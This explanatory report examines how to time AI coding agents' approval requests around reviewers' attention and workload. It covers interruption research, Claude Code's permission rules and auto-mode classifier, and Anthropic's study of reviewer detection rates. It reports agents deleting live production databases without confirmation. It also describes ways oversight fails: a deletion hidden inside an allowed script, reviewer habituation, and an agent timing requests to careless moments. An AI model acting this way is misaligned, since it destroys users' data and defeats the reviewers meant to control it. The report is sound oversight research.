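# Timing Requests for Human Approval of AI Actions to Fit the Reviewer's Attention and Workload

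## What an approval request asks of a reviewer

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in many steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. It can run commands, edit files and call other services. Some steps can do lasting damage, so the companies that build agents often make the software stop before a risky one until a person allows or refuses it. The message asking for that decision is an approval request, and the person who answers it is the reviewer. This safeguard works only to the extent that reviewers refuse the harmful actions they are asked about. The share they refuse is the detection rate, which may depend on when a request arrives, what it interrupts and how many requests came before it.

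A developer who maintains a booking website might be tracing a fault that charges some customers twice while a coding agent tidies the site's database code in another window. The agent proposes to delete a table called "bookings_old". The name suggests that the table is no longer needed, but the agent is connected to the live database, and the monthly invoicing job still reads that table.

The case is invented, but agents have destroyed live databases in much this way. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, erased the engineer Alexey Grigorev's production systems after a setup mistake on a new laptop made it unclear what was real and what was safe to delete. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, traces the loss to a command for Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. In April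 2026 an agent at PocketOS, which makes car-rental software, deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that there was no confirmation step. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, relays a single Reddit post in which an agent passed a live database to a tool that treats it as disposable, and the tool reset all 22 tables, again without manual confirmation. These incidents show what an approval request is meant to prevent, but they aren't evidence about timing, because at PocketOS and in the Reddit story the software never asked anyone for approval.

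### From proposal to answer

The process begins when the agent's model outputs a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments. Here the call is a command that would delete the table. Nothing in the database has changed yet, and the software around the model determines what happens to the call.

In Claude Code, that software first compares the call with written rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, it checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. An ask rule for deletions therefore triggers a request even if a narrower allow rule covers the same command. But the rules match the text of a command, so they can miss some deletions. If the agent puts the deletion inside a Python script and the developer has already allowed all Python commands, the script runs without a request.

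A second model, called a classifier, can also judge proposed actions in the reviewer's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a design. Read-only tools and edits inside the project folder run unchecked. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a fast yes-or-no filter tuned to err towards blocking, and whatever it flags goes to a slower check that reasons before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's prose, so the agent cannot persuade it to allow an action. A blocked agent tries another approach, but after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software stops it and hands control to the user. The classifier still let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but misread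 an earlier remark, such as "Tidy the database code", as consent.

In August 2026, Anthropic made this mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, while still recommending that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). This default lowers the escalation rate, the share of proposed actions that reach a person. It also changes the mix of requests, because one that follows three blocked attempts has a history the reviewer has to learn.

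Once the software requests approval, it holds the action. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines a human-in-the-loop checkpoint as a point at which execution pauses for permission, clarification or other input. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes the process for agents built with the company's development kit. The run records an interruption instead of making the call, returns the pending items with a saved state, and continues from that state after someone approves or rejects them. A developer can store the state and resume the same run much later. The request is therefore blocking, and the table stays in place until the reviewer answers. Stored state also makes deferral (holding back a request until a better moment) technically easy, but the agent sits idle and the database may change in the meantime.

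The request appears while the developer is thinking about double charges. In Claude Code, it consists of a short description, the command, and a question about whether to proceed. She has to recall or find out what she asked the agent to do, where the connection leads, whether anything still reads the table, and whether a backup exists. To do that, she must set aside what she had in mind about the payments.

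In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list what an approver must do at each request. The approver has to assess the decision as an expert in the task would, guard against unintended outcomes, follow the agent's plan across many steps, move between scattered sources, and keep track of the agent's goals, current state and earlier actions. They argue that current interfaces do not support this load on working memory.

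The reviewer's answer can affect more than the action under review. If the developer refuses with a comment, Claude Code passes the comment to the agent as the reason, and the agent keeps working. Refusing without a comment in the main conversation stops the turn. If she picks "yes, and don't ask again" for a shell command, the software saves a rule for future sessions in that repository, so a hasty answer can also prevent later requests.

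She may do all of this, feel careful and look careful in the logs, and still provide no oversight. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, call oversight effective when people can detect faulty outputs and intervene appropriately. They adopt four conditions from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise the risk, self-control (which a fatigued person lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. A blocking request gives her the power to intervene, because her refusal stops the deletion. The other three conditions can change within an afternoon. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, go further. They treat a person who must approve every output as a gate in the process, and say that a gate people pass as routine provides no oversight at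 all.

### Why agents make the review harder

A single AI recommendation, such as a risk score, gives the reviewer one output to check. But deleting a table may be the thirty-first step of a plan, and whether it is sensible depends on the thirty steps before it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that one agent system may contain several model-driven parts, some planning and some executing, and that exchanges between them can hide important information before anyone sees a result. An error in an early step, such as calling a real tool with the wrong parameters, carries through the later ones.

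The developer also has to judge the request without the context she would have gained by doing the work. Had she written the database change herself, she would have chosen the connection and might have come across the invoicing job. She lacks situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding the relevant state of affairs. Mitchell and colleagues connect its loss with the "irony of automation", Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in. Running several agents at once makes this worse. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a developer who keeps three or four agent sessions open and checks in when he needs to. He is one user on a vendor's blog, but anyone who works that way will get requests about work they left some time ago.

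At PocketOS, nine seconds left no time for a review after the fact, which is why a request about an irreversible action has to stop the agent until the reviewer answers. The request also arrives when the agent reaches the step, whatever the reviewer is doing. By contrast, the eight university tutors whom Faas and colleagues followed for three months reviewed logs of an AI learning assistant's past conversations with students, at least five conversations a week. They disliked the repetitiveness but found the work mostly autonomous and tolerable. Nothing waited on their answer, but students had already read whatever the assistant had written.

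Mitchell and colleagues use dual-process theory to explain why it might matter when a request arrives. The theory divides thinking into a fast, habitual kind and a slow, deliberate kind. Routine decisions rely mostly on the first and careful review needs the second, and people do not switch easily in the middle of a task. If this is right, a request that arrives during routine work will tend to get a routine answer. However, theirs is a position paper based on earlier research and developers' self-reports, with no experiment on timing. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a plan is running. This shows that agents place a heavier load on the user, but not how much practice would reduce it.

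### Workload, attention and related terms

Several different things about the developer could make her miss the deletion, though people often describe them all as being tired or distracted. In the table's starting situation, she is rested, it is ten in the morning, and she has answered three requests that day. Each row changes one thing and keeps the rest the same.

| Term | Meaning | What changes in the case |
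|---|---|---|
| Workload | The demand that current tasks place on limited mental capacity | The fault in the other window is a misspelt label, or it is an intermittent clash between two payment processes |
| Attention | What mental processing is directed at, which may differ from where the eyes point | Her eyes rest on the request either way; she takes in the table's name, or she is still thinking about payments |
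| Fatigue | A decline in capacity that builds up with effort or lack of sleep and lifts with rest | She slept well, or she was up half the night |
| Habituation | A weakening response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence | Three harmless requests of identical appearance came before this one, or three hundred did, spread over restful weeks |
| Vigilance | The ability to keep watch for a rare event over a long stretch | She has no other work and only watches for bad requests; the deletion comes five minutes into the watch, or fifty |
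| Interruptibility | How cheaply a person can leave the current task at a given moment | The request arrives as a test run finishes, or while she is holding five values in her head |

These conditions overlap in practice, since a long period of monitoring also tires people and a difficult fault also absorbs their attention. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Rest helps a tired reviewer but does little for one who is overloaded by her current task. A new layout may revive a habituated response, but it will not make anyone less sleepy. Workload and interruptibility are easy to confuse, but even a demanding task has moments when an interruption is less disruptive. These moments, called breakpoints, fall between units of the task, when the reviewer has little to keep in memory. Waiting for a breakpoint does not change the overall workload.

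A reviewer must stay vigilant to pick out the rare harmful request among many harmless ones that look the same. This differs from classic watchkeeping, where a person has to notice that something has happened at all, because the system alerts the reviewer to each request.

Both Anthropic and Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for users no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Fatigue in the strict sense may cause this, but so may habituation or reasonable inference, since a developer who has seen two hundred harmless requests has good reason to expect that the next one will be harmless.

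### Whether, when and what

The system's designer must decide whether to ask the developer at all, what to show her, and when to ask. The rules and the classifier settle whether to ask. The request could show only the command, or also the name of the live database and a list of the programs that read the table. It could appear at once or after her test run ends. Good timing will not help if the developer cannot find out which database the connection leads to. Research on timing treats the display as fixed and studies when to ask. It also has to consider whether to ask, because each extra request may affect how the reviewer responds to the next one.

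### Six premises

The case for timed requests rests on six claims, each of which could turn out false.

1. *Detection varies with the moment.* The developer is likelier to refuse the deletion at some times than at others. The claim fails if reviewers refuse the same harmful actions equally often in mid-task and between tasks, even if the interruption slows or annoys them.

2. *Detection varies with the number of earlier requests.* Anthropic reports such a fall among paid testers, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The claim fails if the rate holds level as requests accumulate, or if hours at work explain the whole decline. In that event fewer requests over the same hours would not help.

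3. *The gain from waiting can exceed the cost.* Twenty minutes' delay leaves an agent idle and lets the developer's memory of its task fade. The claim fails if better moments come too rarely, or are too little better, to make up for that.

4. *A system can estimate the reviewer's state.* The signals might be gaze, pulse or typing, and the resulting inference about workload, attention or fatigue is a state estimate. It fails if the signals add nothing to what a clock and a calendar already reveal, or if they work only in the laboratory, on the people who supplied the training data.

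5. *Acting on the estimate improves decisions.* An accurate estimate could still be useless, because a relaxed developer may approve the deletion as readily as a busy one. The fair comparison is with requests that a system delays by the same average time at random. If reviewers in both groups catch equally many harmful actions, the estimate has contributed nothing.

6. *The estimate stays reliable when someone gains by distorting it.* A developer who wants peace might learn to look busy. An agent whose training rewards approvals might come to send its requests at careless moments, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what an overseer will not inspect could choose its timing accordingly. They present this as a risk and describe no observed case. The premise fails if anyone can shift the estimate cheaply and detection drops as a result.

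A designer can change how an agent requests approval without accepting all six assumptions. A rule that holds every request until the current test run ends needs no sensors. It assumes only that reviewers catch more problems at some times than at others, and that the improvement justifies the delay. A daily cap on requests assumes that repeated requests make reviewers less careful, and that the actions allowed without approval are mostly harmless. A system that uses the developer's pulse or gaze to time requests needs much more evidence to support it, and it creates something that other parties could manipulate.

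## What an interruption costs at different moments

The first of the six premises is that the developer is more likely to refuse the deletion at some moments than at others. Psychologists have studied interruptions for decades, but they mostly measure what happens to the task a person leaves, and seldom how well she deals with the interruption itself. Their usual measure is the resumption lag, the time between the end of an interruption and the first action on the original task.

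### Why a suspended task is hard to resume

Altmann and Trafton (2002) explain the lag through ordinary memory. In their account, known as memory for goals, a goal such as "find out why some customers pay twice" has no special storage in the mind. It is a memory with a certain level of activation, and whichever goal is most active directs behaviour. Activation rises each time the person uses the goal and falls as time passes:

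m = ln(n / √T)

Here m is the activation, n is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal, and T is the time since she formed it. A developer who has returned to her goal 16 times in 64 seconds has an activation of ln(16/8), about 0.69. If a request then keeps her away for 192 seconds, T reaches 256 and the activation falls to ln(16/16), which is zero. Every fourfold increase in T lowers the activation by 0.69, so it falls faster early in an absence than later.

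Earlier goals stay partly active and interfere with the suspended goal, which can direct behaviour again only once its activation exceeds that interference. Cues can help, because seeing the line of code where she stopped adds activation to the goal she associates with it. Altmann and Trafton tested the model against times and errors in the Tower of Hanoi, a disc-moving puzzle in which the solver repeatedly puts one goal aside to pursue another.

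Later experiments mostly support this. In *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, Hodgetts and Jones interrupted people without warning during a similar puzzle and found that they took longer to resume their goal after longer or more complex interruptions. In one comparison that Hodgetts and Jones describe, people resumed more slowly after 18 seconds than after 6. In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008) ran three experiments with interruptions of up to a minute. They found that length and difficulty both affected how quickly people resumed, and that the effect of each depended on the other.

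Hodgetts and Jones found that people resumed a task faster when they had a brief interval before the interrupting task to note where they were. When the visual cues changed during the interruption, people had more trouble recalling their goal. An agent can easily cause the same problem if it edits the file a developer was reading while she answers its request, because the screen she returns to no longer reminds her of what she was doing.

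In *The Problem State* (2010), Jelmer Borst, Niels Taatgen and Hedderik van Rijn argue that people have one mental store for the intermediate state of a task, such as the digit to carry in a sum, and that it serves only one task at a time. Their participants alternated between subtraction and typing, each with an easy version and a hard version that required remembering something between steps. Performance was worst when both tasks were hard, and the drop was larger than the sum of the drops from making each task hard alone. On this account, anyone who switches between two such tasks has to move one intermediate state into general memory, where it decays, and retrieve it later. *What Makes Interruptions Disruptive?* (2015), by Borst and colleagues, applies the idea to interruptions. Two experiments supported the prediction that disruption depends on whether the interrupted and the interrupting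 task both need the store.

Both accounts imply that an interruption is less disruptive at a breakpoint. Suppose the developer is comparing five values from two payment processes when the request appears. The values occupy the store, nothing on the screen records them, and she has used them only once or twice, so n is small. Two minutes later the test run has finished and its result is on the screen. She no longer needs the five values. She only has to remember the broader goal, which she has retrieved many times and which the failed test will bring back to mind, so an interruption of the same length now displaces very little.

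However, the experiments leave out the developer's second suspended goal, which is the task she gave the agent. Her memory of that task fades in the same way while she works on payments. When a request arrives, she has to recall the agent's task first and her payments work afterwards. Waiting for a breakpoint in the payments work protects her memory of it but leaves her memory of the agent's task to fade for longer. If the memory-for-goals theory is right, her judgement of the deletion should depend partly on how recently she looked at the agent's work and on whether the request contains enough cues to remind her of it.

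### Experiments on breakpoints

*On the Need for Attention-Aware Systems* (Bailey and Konstan, 2006) describes an experiment in which people were given the same side tasks either during a main task or between two main tasks, so only the timing differed. When the side tasks came during a main task, people took 3% to 27% longer to complete the main tasks and made twice as many errors. They were also 31% to 106% more annoyed, and their anxiety rose twice as much. The percentages varied with the kind of task.

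The next boundary between whole tasks may be a long way off, so others looked for breakpoints inside a task. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) divided everyday computer work, such as document editing and web searching, into units, using methods from research on how observers split continuous events into parts. They used these task models to predict good and bad moments to interrupt. People interrupted at the predicted best moments felt less annoyed and frustrated, and thought the system more respectful of their work. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments for Interruption*, Iqbal and Bailey (2005) chose moments by the mental workload expected at each boundary. Interruptions at the boundaries with the lowest expected workload led to shorter resumption lags and less annoyance than interruptions at the boundaries with the highest,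 or at random moments.

Finding these moments in live work is harder. The software in Iqbal and Bailey's *Effects of Intelligent Notification Management on Users and Their Tasks* (2008) used statistical models to detect breakpoints and held notifications until one came. It detected breakpoints reasonably well but did not reliably distinguish major ones from minor ones. People still reacted to the held notifications faster, and with less frustration, than to immediate ones. The best kind of breakpoint also depended on how relevant the message was to the current task. So a small pause may be a good time for an agent to send a request about the file on the developer's screen but a poor time for one about another project.

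A developer can approve a command in under three seconds, but even an interruption that short can disrupt their work. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) interrupted participants who were working through a fixed sequence of steps and had to remember their place. Interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled the rate at which participants resumed at the wrong step, and interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled it.

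In the same experiment, participants lost their place after an interruption but did not make more mistakes in carrying out the steps. The interruption had impaired their memory of where they were without making them less careful in general. If that holds elsewhere, a badly timed request could make the developer lose her place in the payments code without making her less careful about the deletion.

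### Immediate, negotiated, mediated and scheduled requests

A system that waits for a breakpoint chooses when to interrupt the person, but there are other ways to coordinate interruptions. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (McFarlane, 2002) compared four methods in an experiment with 36 people. Simple matching problems interrupted the main task, a video game in which players had to catch falling figures.

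| Method | In McFarlane's experiment | For the request to delete the table |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The matching problem replaced the game at once | The request takes over the developer's screen |
| Negotiated | A signal announced the problem and the player chose when to turn to it | A badge appears and she opens it when she is ready |
| Mediated | Software estimated the player's workload and chose the moment | The system waits for the test run to end |
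| Scheduled | Problems arrived at set intervals | Requests arrive together every half hour |

Letting people negotiate when to handle an interruption gave the best results overall, except where small delays in handling it were critical. People seem to choose these moments well. In an experiment reported in *Multitasking and Monotasking* (Salvucci and Bogunovich, 2010), users of a mail program received equal numbers of chat messages at moments of high and low workload, but they switched to the chat at low-workload moments 94% of the time.

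Negotiation fits a blocking request well, because the table stays in place however long the developer takes, and she knows how many values she is holding in her head better than any software could estimate it. But she may not know how urgent the request is, or that an agent is idle until she answers. She also has to remember to come back to it. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* extends Altmann and Trafton's theory to intentions that a person puts off, and explains how something visible can bring such an intention back to mind. By that reasoning, a badge that stays in view should work better than a notification that fades.

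### Programming assistants that offer help unasked

The laboratory tasks above are simple, and most are older than language models. Since 2024, researchers have tested timing with AI assistants that start an exchange themselves. These assistants offer suggestions, and a developer who ignores one loses little.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes Codellaborator, an experimental assistant that sends messages and edits code in response to what a programmer does. It reacts to six events, including running the program, pasting several lines, finishing a block of code, and 30 seconds of inactivity. Eighteen computer science students each worked with three versions: one that only answered prompts, one that acted without being prompted, and one that also showed the assistant's cursor in the editor and allowed conversations attached to particular lines.

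On a seven-point scale of disruption, students rated the prompt-only version 1.56, the proactive version 4.61 and the version with the visible cursor 3.78. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that a visible presence makes interruptions less disruptive, although the paper's abstract claims it does. Completion times did not differ significantly between versions.

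The researchers logged 398 interventions. Students engaged with 53% of them and ignored 35%. The remaining 12% counted as disruptions, meaning that a student turned to the message, found it unhelpful and dismissed or reversed it. Engagement was highest after a multi-line change (73%), a written comment (69%) and a program run (67%). But students ignored about half of the messages that followed a finished block of code, even though finishing a block is also a boundary. Many of those messages only acknowledged the finished code and offered further help, so students had little reason to read them even at a boundary.

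Idle time was a poor sign of low workload. Students who had stopped typing were often thinking through a design or stuck on a problem, and wanted to ask for help themselves. A system that delayed the deletion request until the developer stopped typing might therefore interrupt her at the worst moment, while she is comparing her five values.

Pu and colleagues also report that the largest share of disruptions (18 cases, or 33%) came while students were writing planned code. However, writing code also accounted for 38% of all interactions, so disruptions were not disproportionately common there. Debugging accounted for 26% of interactions but only 7% of disruptions (4 cases). Students who were debugging had just run the program and were looking for an explanation, which the assistant offered. Two of them still objected to being helped after errors.

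Professional developers doing their own work behaved somewhat differently. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, added unsolicited code-quality suggestions to a commercial editor made by JetBrains, which employed two of the researchers. Fifteen developers used it for five days and received 229 suggestions in total. They opened 52% of the suggestions that came after a commit, which saves a finished set of changes to the project's history, but only 31% of those that came after they rejected an AI edit. They actively dismissed 62% of that second group.

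The paper presents this as an effect of timing, but the suggestions also differed in content. The assistant offered to review finished work after a commit, but after a refusal it offered more of what the developer had just turned down, which one participant compared to advertising. Timing also doesn't fully explain what happened when developers submitted an unclear prompt. The assistant interrupted them while they were still formulating a request, yet they engaged 46% of the time, almost as often as after a commit. Isolating the effect of timing would have required the assistant to offer the same suggestion at all three moments.

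*Need Help?* (2024) describes a similar problem in a controlled experiment with 65 students. One assistant waited until the programmer had been idle for five seconds and left at least 20 seconds between suggestions. Of the students who used it, 90% preferred it to an ordinary chat assistant. Among those who used a version with a minimum gap of five seconds, only 47% did, though that version also showed five suggestions at a time instead of three and lacked instructions that guided the model's advice. Students completed more of the programming tasks with either version than with the chat assistant, by similar margins, so the more frequent interruptions did not noticeably harm their work.

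### Timing within a pause of one second

The largest reported effect of timing is on a much smaller scale. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) varied how long an editor waited after a keystroke before suggesting code. They ran three consecutive phases of at least two weeks each with nine developers who regularly used the tool.

| Phase | Suggestions shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
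|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 5,460 | 267 | 4.9% |
| Fixed delay of 0.6 to 1.4 seconds | 1,225 | 189 | 15.4% |
| Adaptive delay | 1,032 | 192 | 18.6% |

The often-quoted rise from 4.9% to 18.6% is correct, but most of it came from the fixed delay. The adaptive method added 3.2 percentage points. Once a minute, it classified the developer as writing or debugging, and it kept the delay between 0.8 and 1.4 seconds for writing and between 1.0 and 1.6 seconds for debugging. It shortened the delay within that range when the developer had recently accepted many suggestions and lengthened it when she had rejected many. The difference between the fixed and adaptive delays just reaches significance (p = 0.045) in a test that treats every suggestion as independent, although the same nine people responded to all of them. Because the phases followed one another, growing familiarity with the tool could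 also explain part of the rise.

The study also reports a fall in "blind" rejections, which developers made within 0.3 seconds, too quickly to have read the suggestion. The abstract gives this as a drop from 8.3% to 0.36%, but the first figure is a share of all suggestions and the second a share of rejections. As a share of rejections, blind rejections fell from 8.7% to 0.36%. This large drop explains little of the increase in acceptance, because even without its 453 blind rejections, the first phase would have had an acceptance rate of 5.3%. The most likely reason for most of the increase is that a pause of about a second picks out moments when the developer has stopped typing and has some use for a suggestion.

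A one-second pause falls inside a unit of work, so it is not a breakpoint in the sense used in the earlier experiments, and an approval request takes far more than a second to read. The result shows that people reject suggestions that arrive while they are busy typing. Al Awad and colleagues call acceptance a proxy, since developers may accept weak code or reject good code for reasons of style. Acceptance would be a misleading target for approval requests, because a system could raise it by asking when the developer is most inclined to say yes. The same team's filter on typing and editing activity, in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025), nearly doubled acceptance and has the same limitation.

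Products use little of this research. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) compared the public documentation of five deployed coding agents and found no mention of an agent weighing how much a message would disrupt the user before showing it.

### Short waits for an agent

Approval requests reach people who have handed a task to an AI agent and are waiting for the result. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied what people do during these waits, which typically last about a minute. They first interviewed 12 people who use agents every day. Ten said they often watched the agent for mistakes, though this tended to feel like wasted time and the agent's running notes were hard to follow. Eleven said they switched to other work. Those who switched had to keep checking on the agent because it might finish,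 stall or need an answer at any moment.

The researchers then built Sidecar, a side panel that lists decisions the agent has made on its own, suggests further directions, and answers questions about the run. Sixteen people built small web tools or made video clips, once with the panel and once without. Their 119 waits for the agent had a median length of just over 70 seconds. Without Sidecar, participants left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time on other tabs. With it, they left in 7 of 63 waits and spent 13% of the time on other tabs. They also rated their attention as less fragmented with Sidecar (a median of 3 on a seven-point scale, against 6 without it), but reported more mental demand (5, against 2.5).

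A person who has spent 70 seconds in her email has been away longer than the longest interruptions in the experiments by Monk and colleagues. When she returns to answer a request, she will have to rebuild her picture of what the agent was doing. Sidecar might make this easier by keeping the cues in front of her. Six participants said that the panel helped them notice unwanted decisions while the agent was still working, and one used what she saw to interrupt a run. This is the closest any of the studies of assistants comes to showing better oversight, but the evidence comes from interviews. Nobody planted faulty decisions to test how many participants would catch with and without the panel, and the extra mental demand might make them review approval requests less carefully.

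### Does a better moment produce a better decision?

Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) noted in *More Harm Than Good?* that earlier research had neglected the interrupting task, so they measured how people deal with security messages that arrive at different moments. In a brain-scanning experiment, activity in response to a message fell sharply when it arrived during another task, and the size of the drop predicted how often people disregarded the message. When the message came right after the task, activity in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, was about the same as when people had nothing else to do.

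In an online experiment from Brigham Young University, people paid more attention to a web-browser warning when it came at a less demanding moment. According to the university's announcement, 87% of participants disregarded the warning when they were transferring a confirmation code, 79% when they were watching a video, and 74% when they were about to close a window. The researchers proposed showing such messages after a video ends or while a page loads.

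This is the best support for the first premise, and it fits Borst's account, since a person who is holding a code in her head has no room for the message. But a browser user can ignore a warning and carry on, whereas the agent cannot delete the table until the developer answers. She may delay or answer without thinking, and these experiments do not show how often people do either. The online experiment also measured whether people heeded a warning, not whether they could tell a harmful proposal from a harmless one. A reviewer who became more suspicious of everything at breakpoints would refuse more harmful actions, but would also hold up a good deal of legitimate work.

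McFarlane's matching problems had right and wrong answers, but everything a player needed was on the screen. The developer has to recall or look up facts that the request does not show, and good timing may matter more for a decision that draws on memory.

Some research on approval mechanisms has not involved human reviewers. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that an approval gate for robots blocked 100% of high-risk actions that lacked approval, and that all of them went ahead when the gate was removed. A program generated the approvals at random, and the paper leaves the quality of human decisions to later work. The test confirms that the gate holds an action until an approval arrives, but it did not assess whether the approval should have been given.

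How far the other findings apply to approval requests depends on what they measured. The findings about harm to the interrupted task should apply fairly well, because that harm follows from general limits of memory and has appeared in many different tasks. The amount of harm will differ, since none of these experiments involved tracing a fault through a live payment system. These findings justify holding a request until the developer's test run ends, as long as the aim is to protect her work and the agent can wait.

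Findings about annoyance carry over less directly. An irritated reviewer might approve everything to stop the requests, or might refuse them, and the studies tested neither possibility. Engagement shows that a person opened a suggestion, which they must at least do before judging it. Higher acceptance could even be a sign of worse review. If developers are more agreeable after a commit, they may approve more harmful actions as well as more harmless ones.

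Reading time is ambiguous in the same way. In the Codellaborator study, students took about 19 seconds to handle a response from either proactive version, compared with 34.5 seconds for the prompt-only version. Kuo and colleagues found that developers took 45 seconds to accept or copy an unsolicited suggestion and 101 seconds for one they had requested. Both teams interpreted the shorter times as a sign that the help fitted the work. But a halved reading time for a request to delete a table from a live database could just as well mean that the developer never checked the database connection.

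The first premise is therefore plausible. Research on security messages supports it directly, but there is no direct evidence yet from agents' approval requests. To test it properly, researchers would show reviewers the same harmful action, in the same display, at randomly chosen moments, some mid-task and some at breakpoints. They would count refusals of harmful and harmless actions separately and record how long each reviewer had been away from the agent's work.

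## How the number and repetition of requests change review

The second premise is that reviewers refuse fewer harmful actions as requests accumulate. The most direct test is a study Anthropic published in August 2026, when it began using its classifier by default to evaluate most actions in Claude Code. The company was defending that change, so the study's design matters as much as its result.

### Testers against the classifier

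Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

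The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a detection rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

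Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Adding their refusals to the classifier's would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. Six cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but there is no sign here that people compensate for a classifier's misses, at least when the dangerous command comes after a run of harmless ones.

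Testers' detection rate also fell during sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. This result supports the second premise, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people at different points rather than the same people over time. Anthropic does not say how the researchers chose when to show the command, or how many testers had passed 50 prompts. If quick testers got further, the late group would contain more people who had been clicking fast from the start. Even if the timing was random, testers who had answered 50 prompts had also been working longer, so the fall could reflect time spent working rather than the number of prompts.

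The 13.6% figure may not apply to working developers either. It may be too high, because people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, or too low, because the testers had no database of their own to lose. The comparison also leaves out harmless commands, and someone who refused one prompt in seven at random would have done about as well as the testers. In an earlier test by Anthropic, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of a sample of 10,000 real tool calls, but the company gives no matching figure for the testers.

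Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, using a model to grade the harm in each. The AI took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, counting actions at the severity level that includes deleting rows from a production database. However, Anthropic drew these sessions from a pool that its safety systems had already flagged, and users chose their own mode. Some developers may well keep manual approval because they work on production systems, where mistakes are more serious.

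The announcement claims that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure, including attacks by outside firms. As described, those attacks involved no human reviewers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, helped Anthropic cut the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%, but those rates don't show how well a person would have caught the same attacks.

### What an approval rate can show

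Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. Alone, the figure proves little. If 1% of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, which is more than these users do. In general:

a = 1 − hd − (1 − h)f

Here a is the approval rate, h the share of requests that are harmful, d the detection rate, and f the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses. When h is small, d hardly affects a. The table applies the formula to four reviewers who each answer 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful.

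| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Catches everything but is somewhat strict | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Catches nothing and refuses for other reasons | 0 | 30 | 97% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Two of these reviewers have the same approval rate, although one stops every harmful action and the other stops none.

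Alongside the 97%, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This is a better argument because it shows that users don't approve everything. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does. A developer may reject a harmless plan because she prefers a different approach, whereas most commands are routine steps that she has little reason to refuse.

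A change in the approval rate over time is just as hard to interpret, even with other evidence. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a shared software project) from AI agents. Between the first and second halves of the reviewers' records, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of the record to 0.79 in the last. Over the same months, approval of pull requests written by people in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

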